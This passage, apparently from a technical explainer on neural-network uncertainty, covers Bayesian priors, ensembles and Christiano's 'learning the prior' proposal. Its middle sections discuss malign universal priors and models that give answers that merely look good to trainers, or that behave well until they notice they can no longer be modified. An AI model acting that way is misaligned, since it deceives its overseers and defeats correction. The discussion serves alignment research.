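where s(z) = 1/(1+e⁻ᶻ), f(x) is the trained network's logit and v(x) is the variance of that logit under the Gaussian. Far out along a ray, f grows in proportion to distance. The variance grows with the square of distance, so the denominator also grows in proportion to distance, and the fraction settles at a constant. Confidence then levels off below 1.

Treating only the last layer this way is enough. If its weights have mean μ and covariance Σ, the limit is at most s(‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ)), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance in the direction the posterior constrains most tightly. If λ is small, the limit can be very close to 1.

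For confidence far from the data to fall to an even guess, the variance has to grow faster than the square of distance. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, add a Gaussian process to the trained network's output. They derive its kernel by imagining infinitely many extra ReLUs, placed at regular intervals outwards from the data. An input farther away activates more of them, and each adds its own uncertainty, so the variance grows with the cube of distance. In one dimension it is proportional to x³, which is close to zero near the data once the inputs have been centred and scaled. The Gaussian process has mean zero, so it doesn't change the network's mean output. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that confidence then tends to 1/C for any number of classes C.

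The table continues the previous section's example, in which the gap between two logits grows by 0.5 per unit of distance. It assumes that the standard deviation of the gap also grows by 0.5 per unit. The last column adds 0.01 times the distance cubed to the variance.

| Distance | Trained network alone | Gaussian over the weights | With the cubic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.700 | 0.698 |
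| 10 | 0.993 | 0.821 | 0.786 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.671 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.562 |

The level at which confidence settles depends on the prior variance the designer gives the weights. As this variance approaches zero, the original network's overconfidence returns. If it is very large, the classifier becomes unsure about familiar inputs too. Kristiadi and colleagues chose a value that kept confidence high on held-out photographs and low on images of random noise, so their choice depends on a guess about what novel inputs look like.

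In one test, a network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes that are hard to tell apart had an average confidence of 98.9% on random noise multiplied by 100. Recalibration by temperature scaling lowered this to 97.6%, while the last-layer Laplace approximation lowered it to 50.6%, close to an even guess. The approximation also lowered average confidence on ordinary test photographs from 96.3% to 76.4%, although with two classes it never changes which one the network predicts.

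The results were less consistent with more classes. A ten-class MNIST network with a last-layer approximation remained 99.9% confident on extreme noise, and only an approximation covering all the layers reduced this, to 55.6%. On inputs closer to the training data, confidence fell but was only slightly better at separating familiar inputs from novel ones. Using an approximation lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on photographs of house numbers from 62.5% to 45.9%. But the chance that a random CIFAR-10 photograph received higher confidence than a random house number rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

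The infinite-feature extension separates familiar from novel images better once it also covers the network's hidden layers. Kristiadi and colleagues set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and counted how many novel ones also passed. For MNIST, the share fell from 24.8% with the last-layer approximation to 3.6% with the extension, but for CIFAR-100 it fell only from 69.5% to 63.0%. A guarantee about the limit of infinite distance is therefore little help with photographs that resemble the training data.

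### Stating the prior in terms of functions

People rarely have opinions about individual weights, but they may believe that a quantity changes smoothly, repeats every year, or is hard to predict for patients unlike those in the records. Many weight settings produce the same function, and the same Gaussian prior on the weights implies different distributions over functions in different architectures. Several methods therefore state the prior in terms of inputs and outputs and train the weights to agree with it.

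Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, do this with altered copies of the training inputs. They add random noise to each input x to get a copy x̃ that probably lies just outside the data, and they choose a wide distribution of answers for it. The training loss is

−E[ln p_model(y|x)] + γ E[KL(p_prior(y|x̃) ‖ p_model(y|x̃))]

The first term rewards fitting the real data. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's distribution is from the wide one, and γ sets the balance between the two terms. The altered copies work like extra observations. Statisticians read simpler priors the same way. For example, a Beta(3,3) prior on a coin's chance of landing heads has the same effect on the best single estimate as having already seen two heads and two tails.

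Hafner and colleagues tested the method on flight delays, with eight facts about each flight as the input. They first trained the networks on the delays of 10 flights, then repeatedly added 10 more, favouring flights for which the networks' predictions were most uncertain. Networks with the new prior had much better log scores on test flights than networks without it, whose scores became steadily worse as they overfitted the few delays they had. When the networks could train on all 700,000 flights, the prior made no difference, and a Bayesian network had a log score of 4.38 with or without it. This was because the training set was large and resembled the test flights, which came from a slightly later period.

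The method relies on the hypothesis that if a network is uncertain just outside its training data, the uncertainty will spread to everything farther away. The experiments with one and with eight input variables support this. Images are harder because adding noise to a picture of one object, such as a bus, does not produce a picture of another, such as a tram. In the experiments of Hein and colleagues, lower confidence on noise did not carry over to photographs of unfamiliar objects.

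Segonne and colleagues also object that in a noise contrastive prior, the uncertainty comes from the spread of the predicted means, so training for more uncertainty also disturbs the means. They avoid this by training the mean first and a separate variance output afterwards. To generate artificial inputs for training the variance, they start from real examples and take small steps towards regions where data are scarcer. In a small regression problem, the variance far from the data levelled off at an arbitrary value without these inputs. Adding some close to the data was enough to bring that variance to the level the researchers had chosen.

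A designer can also use a Gaussian process kernel to define a network's prior over functions. One method, FSP-Laplace, combines such a prior with the Laplace approximation. Weber and colleagues demonstrate it on a network trained on noisy points from a sine wave, using first a periodic kernel and then a Matérn kernel. The periodic kernel encodes the belief that the pattern repeats beyond the data, while the Matérn kernel encodes only a belief that the function is fairly smooth. Correlations under the Matérn kernel fade with distance, as they do under the squared-exponential kernel.

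A network's error bars depend on the approximation as well as the prior. On the same sine wave, Weber and colleagues compared ordinary Laplace approximations that differed in how they estimated the curvature, tuned the prior and carried the uncertainty through to the output. Their negative log-likelihoods ranged from 0.45 to 4.36 (lower is better). Reporting only that a network has "a Gaussian prior" therefore leaves out much of what determines its error bars.

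### Setting the prior for a fine-tuned language model

When engineers adapt a pretrained language model to a new task, they need a prior on how far the model should move from its starting point. They often adapt the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds an update UV, the product of two much smaller matrices that share a dimension r, the rank. A Bayesian version gives each entry of U and V a Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ. Engineers usually choose σ after training, either by testing several values on held-out data or by using a formula that requires the trained model.

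Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, estimate it before training. Each entry of UV is a sum of r products, and each product has variance σ⁴, so the entry has variance θ = rσ⁴. Let g(x) be the gradient of the model's output at x with respect to the update. To a first approximation, the prior then implies

Var[f(x)] ≈ θ ‖g(x)‖²  and  Cov[f(x), f(x′)] ≈ θ g(x)·g(x′)

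These formulas turn a statement about weights into a statement about predictions, which engineers can compare with the data. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues run the pretrained model on the fine-tuning examples and record its errors. If the model tends to err in the same direction on examples with similar gradients, one shared update could correct many errors, and the estimate of θ is large. If the errors are unrelated, the estimate is close to zero. The calculation uses only pairs of different examples, because the error on a single example mixes the effect of the missing update with noise in the label.

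The method uses the labels to set the prior, so the result is not a prior in the strict sense of beliefs held before seeing the data. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes. It is useful in practice because a designer could hardly choose the prior by introspection.

The researchers tested the method on RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with four text classification tasks and between 64 and 4,096 training examples. The method's log score was better than that of the single fine-tuned model in all 46 runs. The estimate took at most 40 seconds, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for fine-tuning. Searching for σ on held-out data gave a log score 0.03 to 0.09 better than the method's, but temperature scaling mostly closed this gap with at least 256 examples.

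The test on novel inputs mixed news articles into three sentiment tasks. Although news articles are quite different from the opinions in the training data, the models were more uncertain about a random news article than about a random familiar text only about 80% of the time. This was still better than the search on held-back data in 30 of 34 runs.

The estimate also depends on the update being small. In simulations the approximation was good for weak priors, but for strong ones its estimate of the variation in the outputs was off by more than 50%. The method is therefore less reliable on tasks that require the model to change a lot. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues leave text generation to future work.

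### Learning a prior from simulated tasks

A prior does not need a formula if a computer program can draw samples from it. A prior-data fitted network (PFN) is a transformer trained on datasets that such a program generates. For each dataset, the program draws a function at random, generates inputs and noisy answers from it, and hides some answers. The network reads the visible pairs, called the context, and assigns probabilities to the hidden answers. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve the average log score over a very large number of these datasets.

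This procedure teaches the network Bayesian prediction because the log score is proper. Write p(y|x,D) for the correct predictive distribution under the program's prior, given a context D, and q(y|x,D) for the network's output. Then

E[−log q(y|x,D)] = E[KL(p ‖ q)] + constant

The divergence is zero only when q equals p, so the best possible network reproduces the correct predictive distribution. The network's weights stay fixed after training. Given a real dataset as context, it predicts in a single pass, without the sampling that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo requires.

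Müller and colleagues checked small networks of this kind against exact calculations. One network, trained only on step functions, made smooth predictions. The exact answer is also smooth, because it averages over many steps at slightly different positions. Another network was trained on sine waves and on sloping lines, but never on combinations of the two. Given context from a slightly sloping sine wave, it predicted a sloping sine wave, which again matched the exact average. In 2022, Hollmann and colleagues introduced TabPFN, a table model of the kind described in the previous section, trained with the same method.

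*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) uses the method to extrapolate scaling laws, the curves that show how a model's error changes as developers add data, parameters or training time. Developers use these curves to decide whether a larger model is worth its cost. Many of them follow a power law such as y = ax⁻ᵇ + c. But a flat stretch can mean either that the error will fall no further or that it is about to fall sharply, and some curves rise for a while before falling again, which researchers call double descent.

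The program draws curves of three kinds. Some fall smoothly, some fall in two to four segments with breaks between them, and some fall, rise and fall again. It picks the segment shapes from published formulas, gives them random parameters, and adds noise. The network trained on 1.6 million of these curves.

The program also controls where the visible part of each curve ends. On a curve with several falling segments, the visible part always reaches into the last one. On a curve that falls, rises and falls again, it always reaches at least the rise. The network therefore never had to predict a break that came without warning on a falling curve. Lee and colleagues excluded such breaks because they judged them unpredictable and expected that including them would make every forecast too vague. Under the resulting prior, a falling curve keeps falling and a rising curve eventually turns down.

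On 72 curves from image classification, the network's typical error was about 2.8%, compared with 4.1% for the best method that fits a single curve. On 16 double-descent curves, the errors were 3.4% and 4.7%. A Gaussian process whose kernel used features from a neural network had an error of about 15% on the double-descent curves, because its general-purpose kernel didn't reflect how scaling curves behave. Among the methods compared, the network was the best calibrated on the double-descent curves but not on the image curves.

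Lee and colleagues then removed parts of the prior and trained the network again. The table gives the root mean squared error in the logarithm of the predicted value, so 0.028 corresponds to the 2.8% above.

| Curves in the prior | Image tasks | Language tasks | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothly falling only | 0.038 | 0.015 | 0.071 |
| Adding breaks | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.051 |
| Adding rising segments | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.033 |

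Adding rising segments to the simulated curves cut the error on double descent by a third but increased it on the language curves, which were mostly simple. A broader prior spreads its probability over more possibilities, so it predicts ordinary curves slightly less well. The researchers show one clear failure on double descent, in which the visible part of the curve only fell and the rest rose. They had excluded such curves from the simulations.

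They also adjusted the prior's parameters by hand until the simulated curves looked like real ones from various fields. The results are good evidence that the method works for curves of known shapes, but much weaker evidence that it works for a kind of curve no one has yet seen.

If the program that generates a PFN's training tasks could never have produced a context, Bayes' rule divides by zero and the posterior is undefined, so the PFN has no correct answer to approximate. The network still outputs probabilities, and Müller and colleagues found that their quality declines even before the context becomes impossible. They trained a network on step functions, then gave it contexts that were less and less probable under its prior. Its predictions were close to the exact posterior at first, but later it copied the value of the nearest visible point.

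Even exact Bayesian calculation can become less accurate with more data when the prior leaves out the truth. Müller and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a prior that allows only two possibilities, a 30% or a 60% chance of heads. After 5 heads in 10 tosses, the 60% possibility has a weight of 0.66, and the predicted chance of heads is 0.50, which happens to be correct. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, that weight rises to 0.999, which is near certainty in a wrong answer, and the prediction worsens to 0.60. The researchers also fitted a Gaussian process to a step function, which its prior does not contain, and found that it modelled the step worse as they added data.

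## Taking the prior from human judgement

A prior that leaves out the truth can give worse predictions as data accumulate, as happened with the fair coin in the previous section. A designer could try to prevent this by using a universal prior, which gives some weight to every rule a computer could carry out. In 2020 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued that universality is a weak guarantee. He thought neural networks have the same weakness, because their default prior is also very broad and does not match what people believe. He considered this a safety problem and proposed a way to take the prior from people instead.

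### What a universal prior guarantees

Write the observations as a sequence of bits, x. A prior P is universal if for every computable prior Q there is a constant c > 0 such that

P(x) ≥ c Q(x) for every x

The best-known example goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1964. Choose a programming language, feed a computer random bits as its program, and let M(x) be the probability that the output begins with x. A program p that is |p| bits long comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so

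M(x) = Σₚ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum covers every program that outputs x and has no unneeded bits at the end. The probability that the next bit is b is M(xb)/M(x). Short programs carry the most weight, so the Solomonoff prior favours sequences with short descriptions.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives the main guarantee in one line. The Solomonoff prior is equivalent to a weighted mixture ξ of predictors. If predictor i has weight w(i) and gives the sequence probability μᵢ(x), then ξ(x) is at least w(i)μᵢ(x), and taking logarithms gives

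−log ξ(x) ≤ −log μᵢ(x) − log w(i)

The left side is the mixture's total log score over the sequence. It can exceed predictor i's score by at most −log w(i), however long the sequence grows. For a predictor with a weight of 2^(−1000), this bound is 1,000 bits.

The bound doesn't limit when the losses occur. An allowance of 1,000 bits covers 1,000 50/50 guesses at bits that a perfect predictor would predict with certainty, or about 100 predictions that put 99.9% on the wrong answer. Over billions of observations that loss is negligible, but a system with little data, or with one irreversible decision to make, could be badly wrong and still satisfy the guarantee.

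The choice of programming language also matters. Sterkenburg notes that the probabilities two Solomonoff priors give to any given sequence can differ by any ratio, depending on the languages. Christiano wrote that any two universal priors reach the same conclusions with enough data. This is true with probability 1 if a computable process generates the data, but for every pair of Solomonoff priors, there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge.

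No computer can calculate a universal prior's predictions exactly. If a program could, a second program could run it and always output a bit to which the first gave a probability of 0.5 or less. The first program would never learn to predict this sequence, which contradicts the guarantee that a universal prior learns to predict every computable sequence. Approximations exist, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) points out that they do not always converge with more data, which weakens the usual defence of an arbitrary choice of language.

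### Prediction through simulated agents

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu (2020) imagines a version of Python in which programmers must type every letter of a command ten times. For nearly every task, the shortest program contains only one command written this way, exec, which it uses to run ordinary Python code. A prior based on this language therefore behaves much like one based on ordinary Python. It makes its predictions indirectly, through a better prior contained in one of its own programs.

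Christiano argued that this better prior may belong to an agent. To predict what a camera will record, one program could describe our universe and the camera's place in it. Another could describe a simpler universe in which intelligent life evolves, predicts what the camera will record, and sends the predictions to the program's output. Nothing about a random program favours cameras over the inside of a star. The inhabitants, however, can reason that someone is probably using the predictions for an important decision, and concentrate on the worlds where that is so. If their universe takes fewer bits to describe than this reasoning saves, the second program gets more weight than the first. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would describe such a universe, while the observations behind an important decision would contain at least a million.

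The inhabitants may have goals of their own. Accurate predictions keep their program's weight high, so they have a reason to be accurate while someone can check, but after that they could give whatever answer serves them. Researchers call a prior malign if it gives substantial weight to programs like this. As with the shape and colour rules for buses, more training data would not help, because both programs predict it equally well.

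*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) sets out a simpler form of Christiano's concern about neural networks. Some questions have answers that people cannot verify. A network could learn to give the true answer or the answer that would look best to the people training it. Both policies earn the same reward on questions that people can check, and the second may be simpler.

### Is the Solomonoff prior malign?

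One objection is that a program that predicts well and later misleads must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu replies that the switch to misleading predictions needs no extra code, because it follows from the inhabitants' plans.

The bound on total error, which other critics appeal to, still allows a few well-chosen mistakes. Suppose the indirect program is 100 bits shorter than the direct one and so starts with 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight. Each time the indirect program gives the true bit a probability of 0.001, while the direct program is almost certain of it, the indirect program loses about 10 bits of its lead. The inhabitants can choose ten occasions for such mistakes before the two programs have equal weight.

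The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, objects that the inhabitants live in a computable universe, so they can't calculate the Solomonoff prior or simulate anyone who uses it. They can only study approximations. A practical approximation would favour fast programs, so it would give little weight to a program that simulates a whole universe before predicting anything, which is extremely slow. The inhabitants could therefore influence the exact prior but couldn't work out how to use that influence. A commenter replied that rough knowledge may be enough, just as an expert who wants a government's trust can guess which signals it looks for without simulating the government.

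In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) moved part of the way towards Christiano's view. Solomonoff induction does not assume that the predictor is a machine inside the world, so it needs extra bits to explain why its observations come from a robot or a brain. A universe whose inhabitants care only about decision-makers does not need some of those bits. But that universe would also have to be simple, produce life fairly early, have vast computing power, and contain beings who care about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

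It is also unclear how much of this carries over to neural networks. Matolcsi (2024) holds in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* that the core of the argument doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. Nora Belrose, who studies simplicity bias in networks, would be shocked if that bias had anything to do with the length of the shortest program. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* attributes the problem to the learner's bias rather than to the goal of prediction, since a model that answered every question correctly could not mislead anyone. But good results in training don't show whether a model is that accurate everywhere.

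Xu's version depends on guesses about unobserved universes, so it is weak evidence about real networks. The worry about unverifiable answers depends only on two policies agreeing wherever people can check them, which is another case of underspecification.

### Learning the prior, step by step

Christiano's proposal, "learning the prior", starts with a labelled dataset, D, and a set of new inputs, D*, from a different distribution. If D were small, people could study it and then label the new inputs themselves. They cannot do this when D has billions of examples, so the proposal puts the lessons from D into a background text, Z, that people can use instead.

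1. People judge how plausible different versions of Z are. A model learns to predict their judgements, which gives Prior(Z).
2. People look at one example x at a time, assume that Z is true, and judge how probable each answer y is. A second model learns to predict these judgements, which gives P(y|x,Z).
3. A search looks for the text Z* that maximises log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y|x,Z), where the sum covers every example in D. People keep judging new versions of Z during the search, so that both models stay accurate on the texts it reaches.
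4. People use Z* to label a random sample of D*. A final network trains on these labels and then labels the rest of D*.

By Bayes' rule, the score in step 3 is the logarithm of the posterior weight of Z, up to a constant. The people supply the prior and the likelihood, and the computer does the addition that would take them too long. Each network only has to handle inputs like the ones it trained on, and people reading Z* make the step from the old distribution to the new one.

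Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, restates the scheme with an example about dog breeds. The people labelling the photographs do not know the breeds. In D every husky stands on snow, while in D* some stand on grass. One possible text describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another identifies a husky by the many white pixels in the lower half of the photograph. Both fit D, but people find the first much more plausible and can use it to recognise a husky on grass. The new name, imitative generalisation, refers to the final network's task of imitating how people generalise.

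The prior can also outweigh a somewhat better fit. Suppose whiteness is easier to judge than fluffiness, so the second text predicts the labels in D more confidently. With natural logarithms, the scores might be:

| Text | log Prior(Z) | Fit to D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a wolf | −5 | −40 | −45 |
| White lower half | −30 | −20 | −50 |

The plausible text's total is higher by 5, or odds of about 148 to 1, although a search based on fit alone would have chosen the other text. The plausible text's advantage of 25 from the prior is fixed, while differences in fit grow with the data. If D doubled in size and the pattern continued, the totals would be −85 for the plausible text and −70 for the implausible one, so the implausible text would be chosen. Bayes' rule requires this, since implausible claims are sometimes true. A human prior therefore gives lasting protection against a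 misleading shortcut only if the shortcut fits the data no better than the right rule.

Choosing a single text can also make the system overconfident. If the totals were −45 and −46, the second text would still have 27% of the weight, but people working from Z* alone would ignore it, even though the two texts disagree about a husky in a field. Christiano intended Z itself to express uncertainty, for example by giving a range for an unknown quantity, but *Notes on Learning the Prior* finds that the more concrete descriptions of the scheme amount to picking the single most probable Z.

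### Can people read and judge Z?

Barnes wants to use the scheme to supervise models that know more than people do. That requires Z to hold everything useful that a network could learn from D. A text with all of a vision model's knowledge would be extremely long, and some knowledge, such as how proteins fold, may be hard to put into words. Searching through texts is also difficult because there is no gradient to follow.

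Christiano first proposed letting another model store Z and produce parts of it on request. People would get help from debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, or from amplification, in which a person splits a question into parts for AI assistants to answer. About a year later, he wrote that he had moved away from this idea and that Z would probably have to reflect the structure of the ordinary trained network. In *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), Irving also considers it likely that Z will end up as a network's weights.

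Barnes had already described a version in which Z is a network with written notes on what its parts do. For example, a note might be that neuron 327 detects dog ears. A false note that calls a snow detector a husky detector would fit D just as well, but people could reject it after seeing that ears, fur and tail have no effect on the detector. The scheme therefore depends on interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. Nobody knows whether such notes could let people use everything a large network has learned.

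Even a readable Z is hard to score as a whole. In Irving's example, four statements are paraphrases of "huskies look like wolves" and a fifth is "tomatoes are usually red." If each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all four paraphrases are true is still about 0.9, because they are either all true or all false. Adding the tomato statement lowers it to about 0.81. Treating all five as independent would give 0.59. People cannot track these connections in a text with millions of overlapping statements.

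Judging statements in small groups does not solve this. *Notes on Learning the Prior* demonstrates the problem with a four-sided die. Suppose the statements are "the roll is 1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4". Any two of them are both true with probability 1/4, and all three are true together with the same probability. If the last statement is changed to "2 or 3", any two are still both true with probability 1/4, but all three can never be true together. A person who checks only pairs could therefore give a high prior to a text that contradicts itself. Irving hopes that some weaker assumption about how statements depend on each other will be good enough, with a safety margin for its errors.

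People's priors may also be poor. One critic of the scheme observed that people are bad at judging the probability of even simple statements, which is a large part of why they need science. A defender answered that people with AI help could adopt the network's prior whenever they thought it was better, so in theory they would lose nothing. This assumes they can tell when it is better, but on novel inputs they would have no results to judge by.

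### Rare failures

Training on a random sample of D* limits the final network's average error but can still miss rare failures. Suppose people label N inputs and the network then answers 10N more, with one disastrous answer per 10N inputs on average. Such an answer has about a 10% chance of appearing during training and about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in use. Christiano accepted this objection and said the scheme would need extra protection, such as adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause failures. He defended the scheme by arguing that adversarial training requires someone to know which answers are bad, and that without the scheme nobody would know this for the new inputs. He also expected the final network to remain vulnerable to small adversarial changes in an image, as ordinary classifiers are.

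Barnes said in a 2021 podcast interview that no version of the scheme yet seemed likely to work, although the direction seemed right. *Notes on Learning the Prior* doubts that even a working version would remove the danger Christiano started from. A network trained to imitate people's labels could still have other goals, and answer as people would only while doing so served those goals. Random sampling makes the training and test inputs alike at first, but a capable model might learn to track the date, or notice that nobody could modify it any longer, and then change its answers.

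## Estimating uncertainty from disagreement between models

The 100 copies of BERT described earlier agreed closely on ordinary sentences but diverged when subject and object changed places. If several networks fit the training data equally well but answer a new input differently, the data did not determine the answer, and the spread of their answers measures epistemic uncertainty.

A deep ensemble, introduced by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues in 2017, applies this idea directly. The engineer trains M networks on the same data from different random starting weights and averages their probabilities:

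p̄(y|x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y|x)

If the networks predict numbers, each outputs a mean and a variance. The average of the variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates the epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) notes that ensembles commonly have five members and that adding more helps little. An ensemble of M networks needs M times as much storage as one network, and M times as much computation for training and prediction.

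Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. During training, dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step so that units do not rely too heavily on one another. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on when the trained network is used. Each pass then drops different units and gives a slightly different answer, and the spread over many passes serves as the uncertainty estimate. They showed that this approximates Bayesian averaging, but with a very restricted posterior. All the samples are variations on one solution, whereas separately trained networks reach different ones. The spread also depends on the dropout rate, which the engineer chooses.

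### Splitting the total entropy

The first section divided total entropy into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. In an ensemble, the members take the place of the rules:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I(y; m)

The first term on the right is the members' average entropy. The second is the mutual information, which is how much we would learn, on average, about which member is right if we saw the true answer. In each row of the table, two members answer a yes-or-no question, and their average probability of "yes" is 0.5.

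| Members' probabilities of "yes" | Total entropy (bits) | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average alone can't distinguish models that confidently disagree from models that all predict a probability of about 50%. The middle row shows a weakness of the measure, which gives very little weight to disagreement between models with low confidence.

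Mutual information also cannot exceed log₂ M bits, the most information needed to identify which of M members is right. For five members, the limit is 2.3 bits. If such an ensemble's average prediction is spread evenly over 1,000 classes, the total uncertainty is about 10 bits, so the formula attributes at least 7.6 bits to randomness in the outcome.

A single number also doesn't show which answers the models disagree about. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide the mutual information among the classes, giving class k a share of approximately Var[pₖ]/(2p̄ₖ). They tested this on photographs of diabetic eye disease, referring the most uncertain cases to a doctor. Ranking cases by the shares of the severe grades, rather than by total mutual information, reduced the rate of missed severe disease among the cases not referred by 35%, averaged over referral rates.

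### Results under shift

Ovadia and colleagues set the standard test in 2019, measuring accuracy and calibration as image corruption became more severe. Gillis and Trappenberg report that deep ensembles deteriorated most gradually and generally did better than dropout. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) followed the same protocol with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and added BatchEnsemble, which needs fewer computing resources because its members share one weight matrix and differ only in how they rescale its rows and columns. The table gives the paper's results on ordinary photographs and at the highest corruption level. ECE is the expected calibration error, and the last column shows disagreement between members as Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when their predictions are identical.

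| Method | ECE, ordinary | ECE, corrupted | Accuracy, corrupted | Disagreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.034 | 0.323 | 55.8% | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.206 | 57.5% | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.032 | 0.308 | 54.7% | 0.008 |

The ranking from 2019 held, but the best method's calibration error rose from under 1 percentage point to about 21. Part of the deep ensemble's advantage comes from its extra computation, and Gillis and Trappenberg cite work in which that advantage narrows once each member is properly calibrated.

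BatchEnsemble behaved like a single network, in that its members hardly disagreed even though it was wrong on 45% of the corrupted images. This may not hold everywhere, since *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that BatchEnsemble had the best uncertainty estimates of four methods on a shifted version of Adult, a tabular dataset. Zamyatin and colleagues suggest that the stronger results in the original BatchEnsemble paper came largely from bigger networks and longer training.

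Other methods that need fewer resources come closer to the ensemble's performance. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) describes a Bayesian network that builds each weight matrix from two smaller ones. It predicted about as well as a five-member ensemble with up to 33 times fewer parameters, although ensembles could still have better log scores on familiar data.

The type of network matters as well as the sampling method. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) took object detectors trained on photographs and tested them on other kinds of picture, including tattoos. On tattoos, Faster R-CNN's detection score fell by about 76% and its entropy nearly doubled. RT-DETR's score fell by about 69%, but its entropy barely changed.

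### Agreement on a wrong answer

Disagreement reveals only errors that the members do not share. Suppose member m's error on some input is b + eₘ, where b is common to all members and the eₘ are independent with mean zero and variance s². The spread between members estimates s², but the expected squared error of their average is

b² + s²/M

Adding members to an ensemble reduces the error from their individual differences but not the error they share. In an experiment by Kang and colleagues, random specks on a photograph raised a network's estimate of the person's age. Suppose specks raised every member's estimate by 10 years, and the members' estimates otherwise varied with a standard deviation of 2 years. An ensemble of five would then typically be wrong by 10 years, but an uncertainty estimate based on its spread would be only 2 years.

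Members of an ordinary ensemble have the same architecture, training data and simplicity bias, so they are likely to make the same errors. In an extreme case from Shah and colleagues, all four architectures reached 100% accuracy by using the handwritten digit and ignoring the photograph. An ensemble of these networks would agree on an image whose photograph contradicted its digit. Similarly, if every member of a bus classifier had learned the colour rule, they would all call a white bus a lorry, and the mutual information would be zero.

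Larger networks can make this worse. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) discusses a 2024 finding by Fellaji and Pennerath that estimated epistemic uncertainty becomes small as networks grow, even with little training data. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a possible explanation from Kirsch that a large network may already act like an ensemble of smaller ones. Separately trained copies would then each average over many solutions and end up agreeing.

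### Prior functions and forced disagreement

One remedy is to build the disagreement in before training. With randomized prior functions, a method developed by Osband and colleagues, member k's prediction is the sum of a trainable network and a random network that never changes:

fₖ(x) = tₖ(x) + gₖ(x)

Near the data, training adjusts tₖ to compensate for gₖ, so all the members fit the same answers. Farther away, training doesn't enforce this, and the differences between the random functions can reappear. Suppose the correct answer is 0 for every x from 0 to 1, and two members have g₁(x) = x and g₂(x) = −x. Their trainable parts learn −x and x. If these level off after x = 1, the members predict 2 and −2 at x = 3. If they continue in a straight line, as small ReLU networks tend to, both members predict 0. Disagreement far from the data therefore depends heavily on the design of the random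 functions.

Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, replaced the random functions with ones trained to imitate samples from a Gaussian process. On simulated data, the choice of function made little difference to the log scores of single predictions, but the pretrained functions gave better joint predictions of several answers than simple linear functions did. They then used the method to choose which molecules to test next in a search for drugs that block a cancer-related protein. It found a molecule as good as the best from a greedy search in up to five times fewer rounds. They had arranged this test so that the prior suited the problem.

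Anchored ensembling instead changes the penalty on large weights so that it pulls each member's weights towards that member's own random draw from the prior, rather than towards zero. The members of an ordinary ensemble all ignore the dead pixels discussed earlier. With anchoring, each member keeps a different random weight on those pixels, so their predictions differ when a speck appears there. However, those random weights also disturb the average prediction, as in exact Bayesian averaging.

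Engineers can also reward disagreement during training. They collect novel inputs without labels and minimise

(error on labelled data) − γ × (disagreement on unlabelled data)

where γ > 0 sets the strength of the reward. With unlabelled photographs of white buses, two networks could lower this loss by having one learn the shape rule and the other the colour rule. Both would still be right on every labelled photograph. The ensemble would then flag white buses as uncertain, and a single label would show which network to keep. Gillis and Trappenberg list several methods that encourage diversity, including Maximized Overall Diversity and repulsive ensembles. They warn that increasing diversity often changes the members' own errors too, so the ensemble may not improve. The reward can also push a network into a wrong answer on an input that all of them would have got right, and it needs unlabelled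 examples that resemble the novelty to come.

### One network, two levels of probability

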